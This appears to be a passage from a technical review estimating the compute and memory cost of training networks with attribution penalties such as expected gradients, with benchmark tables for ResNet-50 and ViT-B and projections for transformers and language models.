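Hesse and colleagues compared their method with EG on the survival data, using the sparsity penalty. Their method had a higher average AUC than either EG with one reference or penalties on input gradients. Removing the biases from an unpenalised network hardly changed its AUC, so the gain came from the penalty.

The AUC with expected gradients rose with the number of references. Expected gradients needed about 32 references to match the network without biases, and did slightly better with more.

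The figure of 32 may not apply elsewhere. EG might have caught up with fewer references if λ had been tuned again for each number of references. The average patient is also an unusually good single reference, because in a linear model IG with that reference equals EG.

They then measured what 32 references would cost on ResNet-50, with two ImageNet photographs per batch on one A100 card:

| Method | Time per step | Memory |
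|---|---|---|
| One gradient, no biases | 0.0086 s | 4.21 GB |
| EG, 32 references | 1.12 s | 14.57 GB |

Expected gradients took about 130 times as long and used 3.46 times as much memory. If the additional 10.4 GB grows in proportion to batch size, even a batch of eight would exceed the card's 40 GB.

Part of the difference in time probably comes from the implementation. Ordinary training of ResNet-50 on the same type of card took 40 minutes per epoch, or about 2 milliseconds per photograph. At that speed, based on the number of matrix products, EG with 32 references should take about 0.26 seconds for two photographs, but the measured time was four times as long. The same calculation matches the measured time for the single gradient. A more efficient version of EG might therefore take about 30 times as long as the single gradient, rather than 130.

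Even so, 32 references would be impractical at this scale. A run of 100 epochs takes almost three days without a penalty. By the count, it would take about eight days with EG and one reference, and about six months with 32. But nobody has shown that an image network needs 32 references, a number taken from a small network trained on medical records. Erion and colleagues used one reference for their image networks. EG with one reference takes only slightly more computation than the single gradient of a network without biases, and it works with any differentiable network.

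### Transformers

No published measurement of EG's training cost on a transformer seems to exist. The closest figures come from Jiao and colleagues, who trained ViT-B, a vision transformer, on ImageNet for one epoch with a single A100 card:

| Training | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.6 h | 33.7 GB |
| CGC | 5.4 h | 64.2 GB |
| Their region search | 5.4 h | 38.9 GB |

CGC penalises differences between gradient-based attribution maps and, like EG, needs second derivatives. It roughly doubled time and memory, which fits the count for an input-gradient penalty. By the same count, EG would take about 8 hours with one reference and 55 hours with ten.

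The region search needs little additional memory because it doesn't use second derivatives. It matched CGC's time only because Jiao and colleagues processed several images in parallel and applied the penalty at every twentieth step. If the 5.4 hours were measured with both of these in place, each penalised step took over 20 times as long as an ordinary one. They report that applying the penalty at every twentieth step worked as well as applying it at every step. If the same were true of EG, training with 32 references would need about 4 times as much computation as ordinary training instead of 65 times, but this is untested.

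The method of Hesse and colleagues does not apply to standard transformers. Attention layers in these models use a softmax, which turns scores into proportions that add up to 1, so its output does not grow in proportion to its input. The output of the smooth activation functions common in transformers does not grow in proportion to the input either.

The sycophancy experiments of Fel and colleagues show that second derivatives are feasible in language models with 32 billion parameters. But their penalty acts at an internal layer, so the software differentiates twice only through the layers above it. With EG on the inputs, it would have to differentiate twice through the whole network. Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), and EG with one reference would raise this to about 18.
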